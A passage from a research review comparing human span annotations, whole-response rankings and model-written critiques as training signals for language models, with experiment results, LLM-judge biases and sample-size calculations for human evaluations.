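The gains on AlpacaEval are large, but each of the first two methods scored worse on another test. Baseline scores also differ between papers by more than the methods improve on them. Zhao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with plain DPO on about 60,000 pairs ranked by a reward model called PairRM. Zhao's team reports that the resulting model won 30.4% of Arena-Hard comparisons, while Huang's team reports 54.0%.

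GAW-PO's benchmarks have known answers, so the judge's preferences cannot affect the scores. Nearly three-quarters of its one-point gain came from two of the eleven benchmarks, a reasoning test and a coding test, while its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 33.3% to 29.8%. Plain DPO did best around β = 0.02 and collapsed at much smaller values, which let the model move further from the reference model. GAW-PO kept improving and averaged 47.8% at β = 0.002, more than plain DPO reached at any setting. This supports the idea that much of the damage from DPO at very small β comes from penalising good text in the rejected responses.

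None of these experiments included human span marks. They relied on tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs, and reward models rather than people ranked the pairs used by Se-DPO. Credits inferred from rankings can reveal patterns that recur across many pairs, but the 86 rankings collected in ten hours of annotation provide little evidence of such patterns.

### A running score from whole-response labels

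A reward model can also learn to score unfinished text. An ordinary reward model gives a meaningful score only at the last token. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains the model so that its output after any token predicts the final reward, given the text so far. The loss has two extra terms, which penalise the gap between each intermediate output and the final one, and jumps in output between neighbouring tokens. The training data are still ranked pairs of whole responses.

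The change in the running score then shows what each passage contributed. For response A, the score might be 0.5 after A1, 0.6 after A2, 0.1 after A3, 0.2 after A4 and 0.4 at the end. The drop of 0.5 at A3 would identify the fridge advice as the fault without a human mark. In a real example, the model wrote 10 instead of 8 when listing the Fibonacci numbers, and the running score fell sharply at the mistake.

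With Llama 3.1 8B as the base, the new reward model picked the winner from the first half of each response 84.7% of the time, against 51.1% for an ordinary one, and was just as accurate on full responses. This does not prove that the model finds faults, because a winner recognisable halfway through may simply have a better style throughout.

Nikulkov argues that detailed human annotation is too laborious for the volumes of data in modern training. Marking and ranking the 80,000 pairs in that paper's dataset would take about 10,100 hours at the 455 seconds per pair that CH-Wang and colleagues measured, and would cost about $167,000 at the $16.50 an hour that Wu and colleagues paid. Ranking alone would take about 9,300 hours, so the objection applies almost as strongly to human rankings and is an argument for replacing annotators with models altogether.

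On ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, the new reward model, which uses inferred rewards, scored 44.9 out of 100, while a model trained on labels for individual steps scored 78.3. The second model was nine times larger and its labels came mainly from software, so the gap shows the value of labelling steps but not of having people do it. Nikulkov also used the running scores as the value model in PPO, a reinforcement learning method. This cut peak memory by 27% and time per step by 19%, but the resulting language model was no better than one trained the usual way.

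### Critiques written by a model

A language model can also mark spans and give reasons, as a human annotator would. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, use GPT-4o for this. The method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o reasons about a response and writes a critique of its strengths and weaknesses.
2. It lists "good spans" and "poor spans", quoted exactly from the response, each of which the critique must justify.
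3. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learns to produce the same kind of critique and lists, and becomes the reward model.
4. During PPO, every token in a good span earns +1, every token in a poor span earns −1 and the rest earn 0.

The table compares Text2Grad with PPO trained on a single reward per response. In the last column, GPT-4o listed the spans without first writing a critique. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a human-written summary.

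| Task | One reward per response | Text2Grad | Text2Grad without critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, ROUGE-L | 0.262 | 0.291 | 0.275 |
| Code, average share of problems solved | 62.5% | 66.1% | 59.2% |
| Open questions, AlpacaEval 2 | 32.4% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

Without the critiques, the method did worse than ordinary PPO on code and open questions, so writing the reason first evidently improved GPT-4o's spans. When the method labelled about 70% of the tokens instead of 30%, ROUGE-L on the summaries fell to 0.196, the same as before reinforcement learning. Many of the extra labels were on function words such as "the".

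The reward model reproduced GPT-4o's marks well on code and poorly elsewhere. On open questions, it found only 22% of the tokens in GPT-4o's poor spans, and 46% of the tokens it flagged as poor were in those spans. It did better on good spans, so much of the gain on open questions may have come from rewarding good text.

GPT-4o also struggled with omissions, as human annotators do. In one example, it criticised a summary for leaving out a writer's fear of rejection, but the spans it marked as poor were "first time author" and "finding a good editor". PPO would penalise those phrases without giving the model any information about the missing fact.

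Wang and colleagues also report experiments with human critiques, but GPT-4o wrote the critiques and marked the spans for the results in the table. Those results show that marks on spans can work better than a single score, and that a strong model can write useful marks for a weaker one. They don't show whether human marks would have been better.

### Revising with and without feedback

Whether human feedback helps depends on how many faults a model can find without it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this in the experiment described earlier by having models revise answers with and without feedback. Of these answers, 2,000 contained planted errors and 1,000 had drawn real complaints.

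The last column of the table shows how often Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the judge, preferred the repaired answer in the cases that only the revision with feedback had fixed.

| Model and type of fault | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Fixed only with feedback | Judge preferred the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted | 86.3% | 95.6% | 205 cases | 54.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real | 70% | 89% | 215 cases | 34% |
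| Qwen3-8B, planted | 42.7% | 77.9% | 574 cases | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, real | 26% | 53% | 274 cases | 54% |

For Qwen3-8B on planted errors, the paper's tables give 49.2% and 80.8% instead, a gain of 32 points where the text has 35.

A language model wrote the comments on planted errors in the style of a hurried user, and the real complaints were ordinary remarks in a conversation, so none of this feedback was a span mark. The comments told the model how to correct the error, which a mark with the reason "factually wrong" does not. In a smaller test, feedback that only described the problem, such as "I think you mixed up cause and effect", raised Qwen3-8B's repair rate from 49.2% to 65.9%, and a bare "wrong" raised it to 59.5%. Gemini 3 Flash gained less at every level of feedback.

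Describing the problem is the closest match to a reason label, although a span mark also shows where the problem is. If the rewriter in the span study repaired 65.9% of the marked faults, the winner would still contain the fault in about 445 of the 1,303 possible stepwise pairs. That is near the middle of the earlier estimate of 290 to 610.

Some features of the experiment make the unaided model look better than it is. Gemini 3 Flash planted the errors that it later repaired, so they were errors it could think of, and its repair rate on real complaints was 16 points lower. The team also discarded about half of the real complaints because each reflected an individual user's wishes, which no model could know without being told. For example, one user asked for a pasta recipe and said only afterwards that it should be vegan.

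### Why the judge missed the repairs

When the judge compared an original answer with a damaged version that differed only in the planted error, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time for every type of error. It did much worse after revision, when the two texts differed in many other ways. Revisions without feedback more often changed tone, length or formatting, while revisions with feedback more often corrected the content. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge favours polish.

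This bias can completely hide the value of feedback. Across all 1,000 real cases, the judge preferred Gemini 3 Flash's revision made without feedback 55.4% of the time and the one made with feedback 32.5% of the time, although feedback had raised the repair rate from 70% to 89%. Some of those choices may have been reasonable, because both revisions often fixed the fault. But in the 215 cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed it, the judge still chose the other one 62.8% of the time. Like the repair rates, these figures are less reliable for real complaints than for planted errors.

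A second experiment suggests that a model is worse at judging fixes for errors that it has trouble fixing itself. Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B, where only one revision in each pair had removed the planted error. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time for errors it had fixed without help, and 72.2% for errors it had fixed only with feedback. When Qwen3-8B judged its own revisions, it chose correctly 67.6% of the time, 13 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same cases.

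A method that uses a model to locate its own faults is limited by what the model can recognise. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplies the attention weights for its own training, a fault it can't recognise is unlikely to receive much credit. A critique from GPT-4o avoids the small model's blind spots but has GPT-4o's own. Don-Yehiya and colleagues speculate that human feedback therefore carries information that a model cannot get by learning from itself or from similar models. They tested only revisions and did not train a model on any of them.

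### Strong and weak models

For a small model, the best substitute for human marks may be a stronger model. Gemini 3 Flash without feedback fixed more planted errors than Qwen3-8B did when told how to fix them (86.3% against 77.9%), and more of the real complaints too (70% against 53%). GPT-4-turbo's revisions also made useful training data without human feedback. A developer tuning an 8-billion-parameter model, as CH-Wang and colleagues did, would probably gain more from a better rewriter than from more careful marks. Feedback improved the strong model's repairs as well, so the two can be combined.

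For a model near the frontier, there may be no stronger model to find its faults. Feedback let Gemini 3 Flash fix about three-quarters of the planted errors it had missed, and about the same share of the real complaints. But only about one in ten planted errors and one in five real complaints needed the feedback, so most human marks on such a model's answers would point to faults it could have fixed without them.

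A cheaper approach would be to have the model revise its answer first, then pay people to mark only what is still wrong, so that their time goes to the faults the model cannot find. None of these studies tried this. A developer who does should have people compare the finished models, because an LLM judge may well prefer the answers that still contain those faults.

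## Testing whether span marks beat rankings

The lead CH-Wang and colleagues found for span marks over rankings could come partly from the rewriter, the loss or the extra fine-tuning. To separate these effects, a test needs more control arms, meaning versions of the training data that differ in one known respect, and more human comparisons of the finished models.

### The control arms

| Arm | What annotators do | What the rewriter receives | What the arm shows | Run in the 2025 study? |
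|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings for the same hours | pick the better response | no rewriting | whether the whole method beats the usual one | nearly |
| Unguided rewriting | nothing | an instruction to improve the response | how much the rewriter achieves alone | no |
| One comment per response | describe what is wrong overall | the comment | whether it matters that people point to the place | no |
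| Marks without reasons | highlight disliked spans | the highlights | what the reasons add | no |
| Marks with reasons | highlight spans and tick reasons | highlights and reasons | the full method | yes |

The comparison with rankings is nearly fair on annotation time, since CH-Wang and colleagues could have collected 301 rankings in the hours they needed for 277 marked pairs. For the training to be fair too, the ranking model should first learn to reproduce the winning responses.

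The arm with one comment per response would need no new annotation. The rewriter saw only the reasons attached to spans, but a developer with the dataset could give it the annotators' whole-response reasons instead. The annotators had just searched the text for faults, so their reasons are probably better than a quick reader's. Collecting written comments separately may cost more. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) cites a finding that a written comment takes about three times as long as a preference label, though the multiple should be smaller for long responses, where reading takes most of the time.

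All the rewriting arms should use the same rewriter and the same kind of pair. Full-rewrite pairs are the natural choice because an unguided rewriter has no list of faults to fix one by one. These pairs did about as well as stepwise pairs in the 2025 study. Each arm should also get the same search over losses and learning rates, and at least two training runs, since one lucky run can make a method look better than it is.

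A test could easily add a placebo arm in which the rewriter gets highlights in random places. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, used this control when they trained a translation system on errors that ten people had marked. The real marks worked better than random ones. But reducing the marks to a single judgement per sentence lost only a little of the gain, so the exact position of an error added little.

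### What the missing arms might show

The closest test of unguided rewriting involved removing abuse from text. In *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, Park (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrite 60 offensive sentences in two ways. The span-guided prompt listed the harmful spans and asked the model to change only those. The unguided prompt asked it to make the sentence respectful while keeping the meaning. Thirty-one people compared every pair of rewrites, giving 1,860 judgements. More people chose the unguided version for 39 sentences and the span-guided version for 15, and the other six had no clear winner.

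The result depended heavily on how offensive the sentence was. For the 30 sentences that Park classed as strongly offensive, the guided version won 14 and the unguided one 13. For the 30 milder ones, the unguided version won 26 and the guided one 1. In one case the model had to soften "That was a dumb comment". It edited only the marked word and produced "a thoughtful comment", which reverses the criticism.

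This result counts against narrow edits more than against human marks, because the guided prompt also forbade changes outside the spans, whereas the rewriter in the 2025 study could adjust the surrounding text. Park also didn't train a model on the rewrites. Even so, unguided rewriting is clearly a strong baseline, and a study without it may attribute improvements to the marks that came from the rewriter.

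A translation experiment suggests that a small model may not use detailed feedback well unless it is trained to. In *Guiding Large Language Models to Post-Edit Machine Translation with Error Annotations*, Ki and Carpuat (2024) asked LLaMA-2 models to improve translations, giving them a bare request, a request with an overall score, or a request listing a human-marked error with its type and severity. Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well with the bare request as with the marked error, and the score helped least. After fine-tuning, the marked errors helped more than bare requests. On COMET, an automatic quality measure that here ran from 0 to 1, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.76 to 0.80 across the three language pairs when fine-tuned on marked errors and 0.72 to 0.74 when fine-tuned on bare requests.

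CH-Wang and colleagues only prompted their rewriter. But in the experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, where many comments explicitly gave the right answer, feedback greatly improved the repairs made by a similar-sized model. Marks could therefore help anywhere from not at all to a lot, compared with just asking the model to improve the text.

### How many comparisons the test needs

Suppose people prefer one model's answer to another's with probability $p$. A standard test allows a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), it needs about

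$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

independent comparisons. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The 169-point lead of stepwise pairs over ranked responses implies $p$ = 0.726. The top of the fraction is then 0.98 + 0.84 × 0.446, or 1.355, and the bottom is 0.226, so $n$ is about 36.

| Difference between two models in the 2025 study | Elo gap | Expected win rate | Comparisons needed |
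|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise pairs over ranked responses | 169 | 73% | 36 |
| Downsampled stepwise pairs over first edits | 95 | 63% | about 110 |
| Ranked responses over the base model | 82 | 62% | about 140 |
| Stepwise pairs over full rewrites | 22 | 53% | about 2,000 |

The number of judgments needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin roughly quadruples it. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a simpler formula for 90% power, $2.63/(p-0.5)^2$, which raises the first figure to 52 and the last to about 2,600.

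The 2025 study collected 263 human comparisons, or about 12.5 per pairing. The Elo fit also uses indirect evidence, because two models' results against a third help estimate the gap between them. With seven evenly matched models, the data are therefore about as informative as 44 direct comparisons per pairing (half of 7 × 12.5). That is just enough to detect the 169-point gap, but only about 2% of the number needed to detect the 22-point gap. If all 263 comparisons had been between the same two models, the study could have detected a gap of about 60 points.

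### Repeated prompts and repeated tests

These figures assume that the 263 comparisons are independent, but they came from only 40 prompts. If a prompt happens to suit one model, all the judgements on that prompt will tend to favour that model. CH-Wang and colleagues allowed for this in their bootstrap, and their 95% interval for the 169-point lead runs from 4 to 247 points. The interval barely excludes zero, so the lead is less secure than the calculation with independent comparisons suggests.

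Adding more judgements on the same prompts provides only limited information. If judgements on one prompt have a correlation of $\rho$, then $k$ of them provide as much information as $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With $\rho$ = 0.05, a modest value chosen for illustration, 2,000 comparisons on 40 prompts would count as about 580 independent ones, and no number of comparisons on those prompts would count as more than 800. Answering the 22-point question would take at least hundreds of prompts, and ideally a new one for each comparison. Lee found that this correlation made almost no difference on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, because users rarely submit the same prompt.

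Testing many pairings also produces false alarms. If all seven models were equally good, testing 21 pairings at the 5% level would turn up about one "significant" difference on average. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, scored six models on the same 1,497 questions and concluded that claims about which model ranks higher can be trusted only if they account for the shared questions and the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the 5% among the 21 pairings, which raises the number of comparisons needed from 36 to about 70. A team that names its main comparison in advance avoids most of this increase.

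Only four comparisons among the five arms above matter, each between marks with reasons and one of the alternatives. Running each on the same 300 prompts takes 1,200 comparisons and, after correction for four tests, would detect gaps of just under 70 Elo points. At the 419 seconds per ranking in the 2025 study, judging would take about 140 hours, four times as long as annotating the training data. Resolving the 22-point gap would take more than 230 hours. For a gap that small, choosing the cheaper method would be more sensible.

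Ties don't show which model is better, so if a fifth of comparisons end in a tie, the test needs a quarter more comparisons. Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements, not counting ties. If the better model wins less than about 55% of them, a proper test will need around 1,000 judgements. A team that can't collect that many should report that its test was too small, not that the models are equal.

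### Contrary evidence from image generation

*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct challenge to the idea that finer feedback gives better reward models. It used about 5,000 images generated by DALL-E and Stable Diffusion from more than 1,300 text prompts. Nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4 for how well it would serve a purpose, such as a phone background or a slide. The team averaged each image's ratings and converted the average into a "good" or "bad" label.

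They then trained two kinds of reward model. The rating model was a small network that predicted the human rating directly from a numerical summary of the image and prompt. The attribute model first predicted up to 12 attributes, eight about the image (such as photorealistic, distorted or chaotic) and four about whether it matched the prompt's objects, descriptions, actions and relations. It then combined these predictions into an overall score using a weighted sum, with the weights fitted to the same human ratings. PaLI, a Google model that answers questions about images, labelled the image attributes, and a similar automatic method labelled the prompt attributes.

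The rating model predicted people's ratings of new images better than the attribute models did. Its advantage grew when the team accounted for labeling costs, since the attribute models needed several extra labels per image. Attributes about both the image and the prompt worked better than attributes about the image alone, but even the full set of attributes predicted ratings less accurately than the rating model.

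The team then ran a test closer to practice. They generated new images, let the rating model and the 12-attribute model score them, and selected 194 pairs in which each model strongly favoured a different image. Three people judged each pair:

| Preferred image | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| The rating model's choice | 25.6% |
| The attribute model's choice | 24.9% |
| Unsure | 49.5% |

That is a tie, but an imprecise one. Only about 294 of the 582 votes expressed a preference, and the 95% interval for the rating model's share of those runs from about 45% to 56%, or wider if votes on the same pair tend to agree. A large advantage for either model is unlikely, but the test could easily miss an Elo gap of 30 points.

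Collecting the attributes was also slow. People took 53 seconds on average to say which image they preferred overall, and 186 seconds to answer eight separate questions about which was brighter, funnier and so on. Images, like short translations, take little time to look over, so the extra questions lengthen the task considerably. Many of the answers were useless too, since raters were unsure which image was funnier 98.6% of the time.

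### When the attributes are known

Collins and colleagues suggested that the result might be poor because PaLI's labels did not match human judgement, the two-stage model was too simple, or the chosen attributes were not the ones people care about. They tested the last possibility by simulating a rater whose preferences they knew exactly. A short decision tree rated each image good or bad by checking whether it was photorealistic, then visually compelling, then chaotic.

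An attribute model trained on those three attributes predicted the verdicts better than a model trained on the verdicts alone. Adding the remaining image attributes made little difference. A model trained only on the irrelevant attributes did much worse than the one trained on verdicts. The benefit of finer labels therefore depended on whether the designers had listed the right reasons for the verdicts.

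The penalty is so large because the two-stage design bases its score only on the listed attributes, so a quality that people value but nobody listed can't affect the score. The rating model can use anything in its summary of the image. Wu and colleagues' segment rewards have a similar weakness because they add up three fixed types of error, which may be one reason their model made fewer factual errors without a clear lead in overall preference.

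Rewriting from span marks is less exposed to the problem, because a complaint that fits no listed reason still reaches the rewriter.

The study is limited as evidence about span marks. It used images instead of text, and its attributes described a whole image, so no label showed where a fault was. A model produced the fine labels, so the experiment is weak evidence about finer labels from people. In the controlled test, the invented rater's verdicts came from PaLI's own labels, which made those labels perfectly accurate by design. Collins and colleagues did not train an image generator on either reward model. The findings show that extra detail is not automatically useful. They also support checking a list of reasons against what decides people's choices before spending money on it.

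### Language-model studies at equal cost

Wu and colleagues' 2023 experiment is still the closest to a test of span marks against rankings with equal annotation time, about 285 hours for each. As of December 2026, no later study appears to have given span marks, comments and rankings the same budget and had people compare the resulting language models.

The closest recent work compares human rankings with rankings made by a model. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, trained three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B, on as much preference data as a fixed budget would buy. They priced a human-ranked pair at $1.30. A synthetic pair cost about one cent. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the conversation and two candidate answers, and a 32-billion-parameter model picked the winner by majority over 32 votes. They trained each base model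 to reproduce the winning answers before applying DPO.

For general helpfulness, $100 to $1,000 bought 76 to 769 human rankings, and models trained on the best human dataset at those budgets stayed close to their untrained level. Human rankings became competitive only at $13,000, or about 10,000 pairs. The model-made pairs produced most of their gain within a few hundred dollars and then levelled off.

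The ranking arm in the 2025 span study had 277 pairs, well inside the range where human rankings did almost nothing. Its small and uncertain gain over the base model is therefore unsurprising, and it is a weak baseline. The parallel is imperfect because CH-Wang and colleagues started from a model already tuned to follow instructions, and Banerjee and colleagues relied on an LLM judge. Banerjee and colleagues checked the judge against two co-authors on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with the two co-authors 72% and 76% of the time, while they agreed with each other 80% of the time.

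Their results also suggest adding an arm trained on model-made rankings. The 35 hours of marking in the span study would cost about $580 at the $16.50 an hour that Wu and colleagues paid, enough to buy roughly 57,000 model-made rankings. If these rankings trained a better model than the marks did, the marks would be a poor use of a small budget, even if they easily beat human rankings. People would have to judge this arm, since an LLM judge may share the biases of the model that made the labels.

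### Choosing the judge

A response from a model trained on span marks may differ from a rival model's response by one corrected claim in a page of similar text, which is easy to miss. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tested whether models could detect an error inside a long response. GPT-4o did fairly well on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but its accuracy generally fell as responses grew longer. It also missed more errors in the middle than at the beginning or end. A reward model that scored each response with a single number was less sensitive to length, but it detected errors best near the end.

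*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes human evaluators who skimmed, matched keywords and trusted fluent, well-organised answers, and so struggled to notice contradictions. Similarly, LLM judges often miss real repairs when the competing answer is more polished.

The test should therefore measure more than overall preference. People who did not mark the training data could use the same annotation tool to highlight faults in each finished model's answers, without knowing which model wrote them, and the team could compare faults per answer. Wu and colleagues' workers checked finished models in much the same way. If a method lowers the fault count without changing preferences, the repairs are real but people may not value them much.

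Using judges who did not mark the training data matters for preferences as well. In the 2025 study, four people marked the spans and four judged the models, but the paper does not say whether they were the same four. If they were, some of the gain could come from fitting their tastes.

If an LLM judge does part of the work, a team can first test it on pairs with a known answer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes two such tests, one comparing a response with a padded copy that adds nothing useful and the other comparing a complete response with a truncated one. Three of the judge models favoured the padded text, with scores between +0.24 and +0.44, where zero means no preference. Claude slightly favoured the unpadded text, at −0.12. All four usually identified the complete response as better. For a study of span marks, the obvious addition is a pair that differs by one repaired fault in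 the middle of a long answer.

Park's experiment shows why agreement on the overall winner isn't enough. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both preferred unguided rewriting overall, as people did, but neither reproduced the sharp difference between strong and mild sentences. On individual sentences with a clear winner, their agreement with the human majority was near chance, with kappas of 0.07 and −0.12.

### Signs of a false gain

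A rise in answer length is the easiest warning sign to check. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites earlier findings that automatic evaluators favour longer responses. If a rewriter answers every "lacks depth" by adding a sentence, the model could learn only to write more. The rewriter in the 2025 study was told to keep each edit about as long as the original, but the paper gives no answer lengths for the finished models. APO-down, the loss used to train those models, made answers much longer in the experiment with GPT-4-turbo's revisions. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how much of a model's success is due to length and removes that part. A simpler check is to compare win rates only among pairs of answers of similar length.

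A gain that appears only under an LLM judge, or is much larger there, is also suspect. In the 2025 study, the stepwise model beat the ranking model under both kinds of judge, but the gap was 253 points with the LLM judge and 169 with human judges. Sampling error could explain the difference, since the interval around the human estimate is wide. The revised answers could also have a style that the LLM judge rates higher than people do. Human comparisons on a few hundred prompts would show which explanation is right.

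The hardest sign to rule out is a gain that disappears as the ranking data grows. Small ranking sets can do worse than nothing. When Banerjee and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on human rankings of summaries, its win rate against reference summaries changed like this:

| Ranked pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41% |
| 230 | 20% |
| 769 | 28% |
| 3,000 | 31% |
| 6,000 | 42% |
| 10,000 | 52% |

Almost any alternative, even leaving the model untuned, would look good next to the model trained on 230 rankings, but the same alternative might lose to the one trained on 10,000. The test should therefore train separate models on rankings and on span marks, using several amounts of each, and plot quality against annotator hours. Collecting 10,000 rankings at the speed of the 2025 study would take about 1,160 hours and cost about $19,000 at $16.50 an hour. If the two curves meet well before 1,160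 hours, span marks mainly save money on small projects.
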